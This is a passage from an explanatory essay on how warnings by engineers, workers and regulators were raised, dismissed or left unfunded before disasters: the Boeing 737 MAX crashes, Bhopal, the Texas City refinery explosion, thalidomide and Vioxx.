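The delegated employees could refuse to find that a design complied with a regulation, but this power did not help much with a hazard that broke no rule. They did not have to tell the FAA about such a hazard, and a review by several countries' aviation authorities found that Boeing's procedures discouraged them from talking freely to the agency.

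### The doubts about MCAS

The earliest warning came from a simulator test in November 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. This was a test result rather than an objection, but Boeing recorded it in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS written between 2015 and 2018. At least four delegated employees knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and Boeing pointed out that no rule required them to.

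In December 2015 a delegated employee asked in an internal e-mail whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". This was the flaw behind both crashes. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS depending on one sensor.

Three months later, in March 2016, Boeing made the flaw more dangerous by giving MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. It made the change because flight tests had shown that the MAX did not handle as the regulations required near a stall. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed.

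On a test flight in June 2016, the new version of MCAS kept working against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft (to set the stabilizer so that it flies level). A delegated employee raised concerns with colleagues that MCAS could activate repeatedly and that a faulty sensor could set it off. Boeing's test pilots were the most dismissive. After a week of e-mails, the answer was "No real requirement violation", and Boeing made only minor adjustments. The employee did not take the matter to the FAA.

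After the same flight, a second engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened to both crews.

Together, these employees had identified the main factors in the crashes before the MAX carried passengers: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activation and pilots' slow response. The fix was conventional and not especially expensive. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. If Boeing had responded to the December 2015 question by making MCAS compare the sensors, it would probably have prevented both crashes, since each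 began with one faulty sensor.

### Why nobody put the doubts together

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, was the person best placed to connect these doubts. He approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, but told the committee that he did not know then that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, though he did not supervise any of them.

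Boeing employees who had doubts had no single decision to oppose, unlike Thiokol's engineers on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch. They raised their doubts with colleagues, who reassured them, and the design stayed the same because nobody had to approve it again. None of them seems to have demanded that Boeing stop work on the aircraft, and it isn't clear that any of them knew enough to do so. Repeated activation of the system would seem much less alarming to someone who assumed that pilots would switch it off in four seconds.

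The FAA's knowledge was just as scattered. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the office that handled pilot training. Within hours of Boeing's decision to make MCAS more powerful, the training office agreed to remove it from the manual. That office did not learn of the decision until after the Lion Air crash.

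Minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The participants agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA also agreed. This description gave FAA specialists who saw it less reason to ask the questions that Boeing's own staff were asking.

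### Objections about other hazards

Some of the best-known objections at Boeing concerned the MAX's lack of a synthetic airspeed indicator, rather than MCAS. This system calculates the aircraft's speed by computer so that it can be checked against the measured speed, and Boeing's newer 787 already had one. An engineer proposed adding it to the MAX in February 2013, but management rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. After the crashes, Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal complaint about this decision. He believed the system could have reduced the risks that contributed to the crashes, since it helps detect bad sensor data. That is plausible, but having MCAS compare two sensors would have been a more direct remedy.

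In February 2016, a Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf complained in an internal e-mail of a "crisis in confidence" over certification. Some of Boeing's technical groups gave the FAA detailed test plans and others gave it almost nothing, so he doubted that the FAA understood what it was accepting. He described the weakness that allowed MCAS to be certified, though he did not name a particular hazard.

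Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX, e-mailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, on 9 June 2018. He wrote that schedule pressure was harming quality, that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Campbell met him five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production over problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production and brought back retired workers to keep up.

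Pierson made the clearest demand of anyone in the committee's account, and he made it to someone who could act. But heeding his e-mail would probably not have prevented the crashes, although it preceded them and people often cite it as a warning that Boeing ignored. Pausing production at Renton in the summer of 2018 would not have changed the software on aircraft already in service. The sensor that misled Lion Air's pilots was a refurbished part from a repair company in Florida, and it was not fitted at Renton. Pierson's concern about rushed work is more relevant to a later accident.

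### Pressure on delegated employees

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Teal and the MAX's program manager, Keith Leverkuhn, both said they had known of it, but neither considered undue pressure a significant problem.

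The figures cover only the people who chose to answer, who may have been more or less unhappy than the rest, and they do not measure how often anyone gave in to pressure. They are still worrying, because the arrangement depends on delegated employees being willing to displease their employer, and nearly three in ten respondents feared what would happen if they even reported pressure.

Fear does not fully explain the silence about MCAS. The employees who had doubts raised them in writing with colleagues, who disagreed. They went no further, and the simplest explanation is that their job was to check compliance and their colleagues had told them that MCAS complied. In at least one case, a delegated employee went along with the company. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed was not working on more than 80% of the fleet. The employee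 accepted a plan to wait until 2020 to fix it, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines about the problem until after the Lion Air crash.

The FAA's own staff had similar complaints. A contractor surveyed the 7,147 employees of its aviation safety organization between October 2019 and February 2020, and 1,814 replied. Of these, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% believed that nobody would address them, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why people did not report. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because only a quarter of employees responded and two crashes were in the news. Still, the responses suggest that many of these employees felt more able to raise concerns than to get them addressed.

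### When the FAA's own specialists objected

The committee believed the MAX might have been safer if Boeing's employees had taken their doubts to the FAA. That depends on how the FAA would have responded, and in several cases FAA managers overruled their own specialists.

One dispute concerned the lithium batteries on the Boeing 787, which catch fire more easily than older types. Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer, testified that during certification another FAA engineer proposed enclosing them in a steel container. FAA managers did not back the engineer and left the decision to Boeing's delegated employees, who concluded that the batteries met the FAA's conditions without a container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet until April. It then required a steel container, vented to the outside. Nobody died. The case is unusually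 good evidence that an overruled objection was right, because the hazard appeared and the FAA adopted the remedy its engineer had proposed.

Ali Bahrami, who ran the responsible FAA office, defended the original decision in 2013. He said the FAA had always known the hazards and had done its best with the knowledge it had.

A larger dispute arose over the cables that move the MAX's rudder. If an engine bursts, fragments can cut an aircraft's controls. This happened to a DC-10 in 1989, and 112 people died when it crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that putting larger or new engines on the 737 would mean reassessing how well the plane's controls were protected. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design.

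At least six FAA specialists refused to agree, which triggered a formal safety review. The board in charge appointed a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the managers' approach did not meet the regulations' minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The manager with the final say answered that everyone had followed the rules and procedures, and the FAA certified the MAX in March. By the committee's count, he had overruled at least 18 officials, 13 of them technical experts.

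Unlike Boeing's employees, these specialists knew the whole problem, agreed on it and had a written procedure that required someone to answer them. But the procedure did not require a good answer or let the panel withhold approval. It is harder to say whether they were right about the danger, because the cables played no part in either crash and engines burst so rarely that a weak design could fly for decades without anyone discovering the weakness.

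Three unions representing FAA staff raised another objection in February 2017, when they sent the head of aircraft certification a report opposing a plan to shift engineers from checking designs in advance to auditing them afterwards. They argued that audits would probably miss unsafe features and that a profit-making company could not always be relied on to judge its own designs. The FAA carried out the reorganization that July.

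The FAA's conduct between the two crashes is another reason to doubt that information alone would have been enough. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. That would be one crash every three years if the fleet flew for 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding them, and the next crash came within three months.

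### Boeing's answer, and the limits of the evidence

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had followed the regulations, and the committee's report largely supports this. The committee concedes that not every failure to inform the FAA broke a rule, and concludes that the rules themselves were inadequate. Boeing also disputed particular findings. Its lawyer wrote in September 2020 that the participants in the 2013 meeting had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but he left out the part of the record about describing it differently to outsiders. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing still maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manual were valid.

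The compliance defence is a good answer to an accusation of lawbreaking. But if an aircraft with this flaw could comply, asking employees only whether it complied was bound to miss some hazards, which matters more to the question of dissent. A later version of Boeing's design requirements specified that MCAS must not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". The version of MCAS in the June 2016 test flight probably would not have met that requirement.

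The committee's staff already knew which part had failed when they went through Boeing's records. As with the shuttle, nobody has counted the engineers' doubts about other parts or how many of those doubts led to changes. One party's staff wrote the report, and whistleblowers supplied some of its evidence. But the main exchanges about MCAS are recorded in Boeing's own emails, so the evidence for them depends much less on memory or politics than the evidence for the conversation between Pierson and Campbell does.

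### Reforms and later accidents

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with delegated employees, and it barred companies from blocking those employees' contact with the FAA. It addressed retaliation and the missing route to the regulator, but it did not give employees the power to stop a design that worried them if it complied with regulations.

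The law also called for a panel of outside experts, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganized its delegated staff to protect them from their managers. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

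On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the plug during a repair, and nobody had replaced the four bolts that held it in place or recorded the work. In its 2025 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. The blowout was much closer to what Pierson had feared in 2018 than either crash was, but it happened five and a half years later, after Boeing had changed many of its procedures.

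In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the colleague had found that the aircraft did not comply. If the allegation is true, the pressure that Boeing's staff reported in 2016 persisted nearly three years after Congress outlawed it. But the FAA learned of this dispute, and the delegated employee, unlike the people who questioned MCAS, could cite a rule that had been broken.

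## Chemical-plant investigations: Bhopal and Texas City

Staff at a refinery or chemical plant often have no single decision, such as a launch, to oppose. The plant runs every day unless somebody stops it, and its valves and gauges can wear out and its maintenance budget shrink for years before anyone gets hurt. Workers and company experts had warned of danger long before a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of poison gas in December 1984, and long before an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in March 2005. At Texas City, the managers who received the warnings largely agreed with them.

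### The gas leak at Bhopal

The Bhopal plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American company Union Carbide held 50.9% of its shares, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a 2010 advocacy article in CounterPunch. The plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a poisonous and highly reactive liquid that it began producing in February 1980 (Bloch, *Learning from Bhopal*, 2017).

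Methyl isocyanate (MIC) gives off heat when it reacts with water. In a closed tank, the heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, a cycle called a runaway reaction. The liquid turns to gas and the pressure climbs until a relief valve opens. The Bhopal plant had refrigeration to keep the MIC at about 0°C, a scrubber to neutralize escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it.

At 11 p.m. on 2 December 1984 an operator noticed that the pressure in one tank was higher than normal, though still within its working range. Soon after midnight the pressure was rising fast. According to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, an account by the British safety regulator, the operator went out to the tank, heard it rumbling and felt its heat. The relief valve then released the gas, which drifted over nearby housing. The official immediate death toll was around 2,500,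 and many more people died later.

### Who had warned, and whom

Much of the public information about the earlier warnings comes from campaigners for the victims, though they draw partly on Union Carbide's own documents. On 9 February 1982, a leak of phosgene, another poison gas, endangered the lives of 16 workers. Senior executives of the American parent were visiting the plant that day, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 05*. The union leader Hattim Jariwala counted at least ten accidents during the plant's "Safety Week" in April.

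In May 1982, two and a half years before the disaster, the parent company sent its own safety experts to survey the MIC unit and two others. Their confidential report warned of a possible leak, so the parent had its own specialists' warning as well as the workers' complaints.

Whatever repairs followed that survey, the plant's main defences were not working in December 1984. According to Union Carbide's own later report, quoted in the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, staff had put the scrubber on standby on 23 October, after the MIC unit stopped production, and had taken the flare tower out of service for maintenance. The plant still needed the scrubber while the unit was idle, because 183,000 pounds of MIC remained in storage. The MIC in the tank was at 15 to 20°C. Union Carbide's investigators acknowledged that colder MIC would have reacted more slowly and left considerably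 more time to respond.

The most specific warning concerned another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia. The company had used the blueprints of that plant's MIC unit to build the one in Bhopal, according to the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*. On 11 September 1984, management received a safety survey of the Institute unit that described how water leaking from a condenser could start a runaway reaction in a storage tank. Some officials also feared that staff would respond too slowly to save the tank, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waxman Hits Carbide on Leak Perils* reported when a congressman released the memo in January 1985.

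At news conferences covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*, Union Carbide played down the memo and denied that the Institute plant endangered its neighbours. But it had already shut the MIC unit there because of Bhopal. The unit stayed closed for several months while the company installed $5 million worth of safety equipment, according to the National Academies. If managers had instead responded to the memo in September by checking the Bhopal plant, they could have found a warm tank and would have had six weeks to keep the scrubber from going on standby.

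### The sabotage account

Union Carbide's investigators reported in March 1985 that 120 to 240 gallons of water had entered the tank "inadvertently or deliberately", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. The company later maintained that a disgruntled worker had let the water in on purpose. Many of its critics think the water leaked in while workers were washing out nearby pipes.

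The company's own evidence weakens the sabotage account. Its first inquiry did not rule out an accident, and three months before the disaster its experts had warned that water could accidentally enter a similar tank. Sabotage would also explain only how the reaction began, not why the tank was warm and the scrubber and flare were out of use. Those were the conditions that a safety objection could have changed.

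### How the Texas City tower overflowed

The evidence about Texas City is much better. U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigators reviewed over 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

On 23 March 2005 operators were restarting a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without draining any. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet and was faulty. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet and falling, when the liquid had reached 158 feet. Ten minutes later liquid spilled into a pipe at the top and forced open three relief valves. The valves discharged into a drum with a 113-foot stack open to the air, and the liquid shot out of the stack. It evaporated as it fell, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary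 trailers, the nearest of which BP had placed 121 feet from the drum.

Staff had reported the faulty gauge during the shutdown. Supervisors did not dispute the fault, but they decided there was too little time to fix it and postponed the repair until after the restart. When technicians began testing the alarms, a supervisor told them there was no time for more checks, then initialled a form to show that the checks were complete.

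BP's policy also required a formal safety review before such a restart, and senior managers had to sign off that everyone who wasn't needed had left the area. Nobody carried out the review, because the safety coordinator for that part of the refinery did not know that it applied. The unit started anyway, because in practice a startup could go ahead without the sign-off.

EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that BP's own investigators emphasized the staff's failure to follow procedures. The staff had broken procedures, but the liquid had also risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, and the operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

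### The stack that nobody replaced

The drum and stack were a 1950s design. In a safer system, a large drum catches the liquid and a flare burns the remaining vapour. Amoco owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999. An Amoco safety standard prohibited new open stacks and required the company to convert old ones during major modifications. But in 1997 Amoco replaced this drum and stack with similar equipment. Engineers, planners and one regulator gave Amoco and BP several other opportunities to change the refinery's stacks.

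| Years | Proposal or demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Amoco's planners proposed eliminating open stacks. | Amoco left separate funding out of its ten-year plan because it expected no regulation to require the work. |
| 1992–94 | The federal workplace safety regulator cited the refinery over relief valves on another unit. | Amoco contested the citation, and the regulator withdrew it in a settlement. |
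| 1993 | An environmental project would have replaced every stack with a flare. | Amoco declined to pay the $400 million cost. |
| Early 2002 | Contractors asked whether a new flare line should also serve the unit that later exploded. | BP chose a smaller pipe, which saved $150,000. |
| 2002–03 | A project team considered connecting the unit to a flare. | The estimated cost of the refinery-wide project rose from $6 million to $89 million, and BP narrowed it to meeting a benzene limit. |

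The 1993 and 2002–03 projects were attempts to comply with environmental rules, and the contractors in early 2002 were asking about the size of a pipe, so not all of these were ignored safety objections. Still, flammable material had escaped from this stack in eight serious incidents before 2005. BP's databases recorded five of them as environmental releases and omitted the other three.

The explosion killed 15 people and cost more than $1.5 billion. Counting only money, the $89 million project that BP refused in 2003 would have been worthwhile if it removed a 6% chance of one such accident. The $400 million project that Amoco refused in 1993 would have had to remove a 27% chance. Amoco's refusal is therefore easier to defend, although neither company knew how much an accident would cost, and the deaths are not included in these figures.

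### The Telos survey and the budget

In 1999 BP's head of refining ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs. One refinery's leader thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier ones and refused to carry it out in full. The Texas City refinery cut close to the full 25%.

In 2002 a new director found the Texas City refinery "in complete decline" and, in consultation with BP's head office in London, ordered a study. The study found more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended $235 million in extra maintenance spending, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities. A follow-up analysis traced the plant's condition to a decade of cuts and found that staff did not usually challenge the cuts. That October a senior executive told refinery leaders that refining was in financial "crisis mode".

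Three workers died at the Texas City refinery in 2004, and a ruptured pipe caused a $30 million fire. Late that year, the head of the site hired the Telos Group, a consultancy, to assess its safety culture. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including 69 supervisors. They reported in January 2005 that pressure for production, lack of time and understaffing were the main causes of accidents. They also found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Employees said they had pointed out dangerous conditions that were left uncorrected because "the unit cannot come down now".

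The consultants' explanation was that injury rates and budgets counted for or against managers while they were in the job, whereas the consequences of poor maintenance might come later, "on someone else's watch". The consultants added that they had never seen so many changes of leadership in such a short period.

The site's leaders accepted the findings. BP's refining executives had already asked for another 25% budget cut for 2005, and the head of the site had argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. In February 2005 he and his managers presented the Telos findings to two senior executives, along with slides from a talk that included the line "Texas City is not a safe place to work". They asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget for the refinery, which had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

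A safety plan dated 15 March warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Two days later, the head of the site wrote that the evidence in the Telos report was strong and that "I accept my responsibility for the results". The tower overflowed on 23 March. By then it was too late to replace the stack, even with new money, but repairing a gauge or completing a safety review might still have prevented the deaths.

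### Disbelieved and unfunded warnings

Managers disbelieve an objection when they think the hazard is smaller than the objector claims, and better evidence can change their minds. NASA's booster managers disbelieved Thiokol's engineers, and Union Carbide, at least publicly, disbelieved the Institute memo. An objection is unfunded when managers accept it but do not pay to act on it. More evidence then adds little, because they already agree. At Texas City, for example, the Telos consultants told managers much of what BP's own study had told them in 2002.

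Managers at Texas City could accept a warning and still leave the repair unfunded for years, because they could promise to do it later and keep the plant running rather than choose between repair and shutdown. Suppose, as an invented example, that a neglected plant has a 3% chance of disaster each year. The chance in any week is about 0.06%, which seems too small to justify a shutdown, but over ten years it adds up to 26%. Postponing an $89 million repair for a week saves only the interest, about $170,000 at 10% a year, while a 0.06% chance of losing $1.5 billion is an expected loss of about $900,000. An annual budget obscures this comparison because it shows the whole $89 million as saved.

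The obvious remedy is to set a deadline for the repair and require the unit to shut down if the work isn't finished by then. Workers on BP's Deepwater Horizon well had stop-work authority in 2010, but that authority is better suited to a dangerous task than to a plant that becomes slightly more dangerous each week.

Agreement was weaker in London than in Texas. A BP vice president told the Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because its injury rate had improved. That rate mostly reflects falls and similar accidents, so it is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, found that BP had mistakenly relied on injury rates in this way at all five of its American refineries. BP also combined the refineries' figures before they reached senior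 managers, who no longer saw each plant separately in formal reports.

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and a failure to invest had impaired safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel, whose charter barred it from assigning blame, said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funds because of cost. The Board's conclusion is better supported for Texas City, because the Board cites specific projects and repairs that managers dropped or postponed for lack of money or time.

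Texas City's problems were common within BP, so it is hard to know how much the warnings there should have alarmed anyone. The company's auditors reviewed 35 of its businesses in 2004 and found weak leadership and accountability in 28. The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, including Cherry Point, where it thought relations between managers and staff were very open. It found no such openness at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A fatal fire later struck the Toledo refinery, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report on it referred back to Texas City, according to the Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025).

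## Drug safety: thalidomide, Vioxx and Ranbaxy

BP restarted its refinery unit without a sign-off that company policy required. A drug company in the United States cannot skip approval so easily, because it needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used this requirement to keep thalidomide, a sleeping pill that causes severe birth defects, off the American market. Her job was to decide whether the drug could be sold, and she did not work for the company that wanted to sell it, although people often hold her up as a model for employees who object.

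Two later objectors had no such power. David Graham, also at the FDA, warned about the painkiller Vioxx after millions of people had taken it. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian company Ranbaxy, found that the company had invented test data.

### The 60-day rule

Kelsey worked under a law that the U.S. Congress (1938) passed after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed 107 people. A company had to submit safety tests for a new drug, and its application took effect on the sixtieth day unless the FDA intervened. The agency could postpone that date to at most 180 days after filing. After offering a hearing, it could also refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or if it had too little information to judge whether the drug was safe.

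The company had to show that its drug was safe, but the application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act within sixty days. In her account, which the FDA published, Kelsey recalled that reviewers got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day. She had heard of one application that took effect because the FDA missed the deadline.

It was simpler for reviewers to write to a company that its application was incomplete, listing the gaps, than to refuse it formally. When the company resubmitted, a new 60-day period began. Kelsey sent her first such letter about thalidomide on 10 November 1960, according to the Scientific American podcast episode *Was Thalidomide Safe?* The 1938 law allowed refusal for insufficient information, so the episode's presenter is wrong to say that Kelsey had to prove the drug unsafe to turn it down.

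### What the reviewers asked for

The application came in September 1960 from William S. Merrell, a Cincinnati company that had licensed thalidomide from its German maker, Grünenthal. Kelsey had been at the FDA for a month, and her supervisors gave her the file because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review.

Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, reviewed the studies in people, while Lee Geismar reviewed the chemistry and Jiro Oyama the animal tests. Any one of them could hold up the application, and all three found problems. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. Oyama questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals absorbed it poorly, so the fact that they survived large doses was weak evidence that it was safe for people. Most of the 30 or so doctors' reports were testimonials rather than proper studies. The historian Warsh (2018) points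 out that the popular story of one woman against a powerful company leaves out this team.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the hands and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls.

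The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult, it might also injure a fetus exposed for as long. FDA doctors had also recently learned of other drugs that harmed newborns. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. The company would not do another study but offered to print a warning on the label.

### Pressure from Merrell

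Murray repeatedly phoned, wrote and visited. He wanted thalidomide on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to him that the burden of proof was on the applicant, and complained that he had known about the neuritis without "forthrightly" disclosing it. Murray went to her superior, Ralph Smith, about the letter. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Murray called it "somewhat libelous" and asked whether the FDA might reconsider it. Smith told him that the agency backed Kelsey.

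Thiokol's engineers lost their manager's support when a customer applied similar pressure. Smith had less reason to give way, because the FDA did not depend on Merrell for its income. In September Merrell brought the doctors who had tested thalidomide to a meeting, where some of them criticized the FDA for obstructing the drug. The criticism stopped when someone asked whether it was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

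Kelsey turned the application down four times, according to UChicago Medicine, but she did not predict the birth defects. She described her objections as largely theoretical and said she had worried more about neuritis. In autumn 1961 the FDA and Merrell discussed releasing thalidomide with a statement that its safety in pregnancy was unknown. On 30 November Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug in Germany after reports of deformed babies. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

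If the German news had come a year later, the FDA might well have cleared thalidomide with a warning. The warning would have protected only some women, because the drug does its damage between about the 27th and 40th day after conception, when many do not know they are pregnant. Kelsey's requests for data kept the drug off the market long enough for evidence to arrive from countries where it was already sold. The delay did little harm, since doctors already had other sleeping pills.

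### The harm avoided, and the harm that happened anyway

FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits Kelsey with saving "perhaps thousands" of people from death or lifelong disability. That estimate is plausible, because the United States was the world's largest drug market and the worldwide toll was high. UChicago Medicine puts it at roughly 8,000 babies born with missing or malformed limbs, and another 5,000 to 7,000 who may have died in the womb. But the estimate cannot be exact, because the American toll would have depended on how many women took thalidomide during the two weeks of pregnancy when it causes such harm. If Merrell had begun selling the drug in November 1960, it would have been on sale for about a year before the German withdrawal.

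Kelsey's approval was also needed only for sales. The 1938 law exempted drugs under investigation, and Merrell gave thalidomide to 1,267 doctors, telling some of them not to bother much with records. An FDA investigation in 1962 found that nearly 20,000 patients had received the drug, 624 of them pregnant, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*. After the German withdrawal, Merrell at first warned only the few dozen doctors named in its application. It did not contact the others until February or March.

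The FDA linked 17 deformed babies in the United States to thalidomide, ten of them to Merrell's samples and seven to pills from abroad. Kelsey doubted that these were all the cases, since records were poor and nobody had counted miscarriages or stillbirths. Wadman reported in *Nature* that thirteen Americans later sued four companies, arguing that thalidomide had harmed more people than officials recognized. The writer Jennifer Vanderbes concluded that the drug had probably harmed scores of Americans, according to *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, a survivors' website.

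Under the U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company could no longer sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it, however long the agency took. The law also directed the FDA to require doctors to tell patients when a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, with some exceptions.

### Warnings inside Grünenthal

Grünenthal received warnings earlier than the FDA did. The neuritis was the main reason Germany made thalidomide a prescription drug, and the European makers' labels mentioned it, but Kelsey did not know this when she began her review. During the criminal trial of company staff, The Sydney Morning Herald reported the accusation that they had systematically brushed aside reports of harmful reactions.

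Medical Xpress (2012) described more serious claims from an affidavit in an Australian lawsuit. The affidavit claimed that some of Grünenthal's own staff refused to take thalidomide about six months before the company withdrew it, and that company lawyers warned repeatedly in 1961 that Grünenthal had been negligent in not adequately warning doctors and consumers. Staff who only refused the pill protected themselves without objecting to anyone who could withdraw it. The lawyers did object, if the affidavit is right, but the company could overrule them and keep selling the drug.

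No court established whether these claims were true of the company as a whole. German prosecutors prepared a 972-page indictment, according to Time, but the case against nine executives and researchers ended without a verdict, and the company avoided legal liability (Los Angeles Times, 2012). Grünenthal maintained that it had followed all the protocols for clinical trials, according to Medical News Today.

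### What Merck's scientists knew about Vioxx

Under the 1962 law, the FDA could withdraw an approved drug if new evidence meant that it was no longer "shown to be safe", so a company formally still had to be able to justify a drug already on sale. The history of Vioxx, which the American company Merck launched in 1999, suggests that the burden of proof shifted in practice.

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. They can cause stomach bleeding because COX-1 helps protect the stomach. Vioxx spared the stomach by blocking mainly COX-2. But COX-2 helps the body make a substance that discourages blood clots, while COX-1 helps make one that promotes them. Blocking COX-2 alone might therefore cause clots and heart attacks.

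Merck's scientists discussed this risk in e-mails before the launch. In 1997, Alise Reicin wrote that the possibility of more heart problems was "of great concern". She suggested keeping people at high risk of heart disease out of a trial so that a difference between Vioxx and the other drug would not be evident. The *Wall Street Journal* published the e-mails in 2004, and Merck said that such messages had been taken out of context.

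In 2000 the VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. In 2005 the journal's editors objected that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three well before publication. Merck replied that those three happened after a cut-off date set in advance, and that it had reported them to the FDA.

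VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, because its patients needed a painkiller, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, wrote in an e-mail in March 2000 that the heart problems were "clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked, as the company had feared. In public, Merck favoured the explanation that naproxen protected the heart.

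Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevented well under half in most large trials. Merck's explanation had some basis, since four heart attacks are too few to give a reliable ratio, and the company could point to placebo trials in which Vioxx patients had no clear excess. But it was a generous reading of the evidence, and Merck had a best-selling drug to protect. Neither Reicin nor Scolnick asked in these e-mails for Merck to keep Vioxx off the market, so the e-mails are better evidence of what the company knew than of dissent it rejected.

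The FDA could not order Merck to change the Vioxx label, because Congress did not give it that power until 2007. After long negotiations, Merck added the VIGOR results to the label in April 2002, about two years after first seeing them.

### David Graham's analysis

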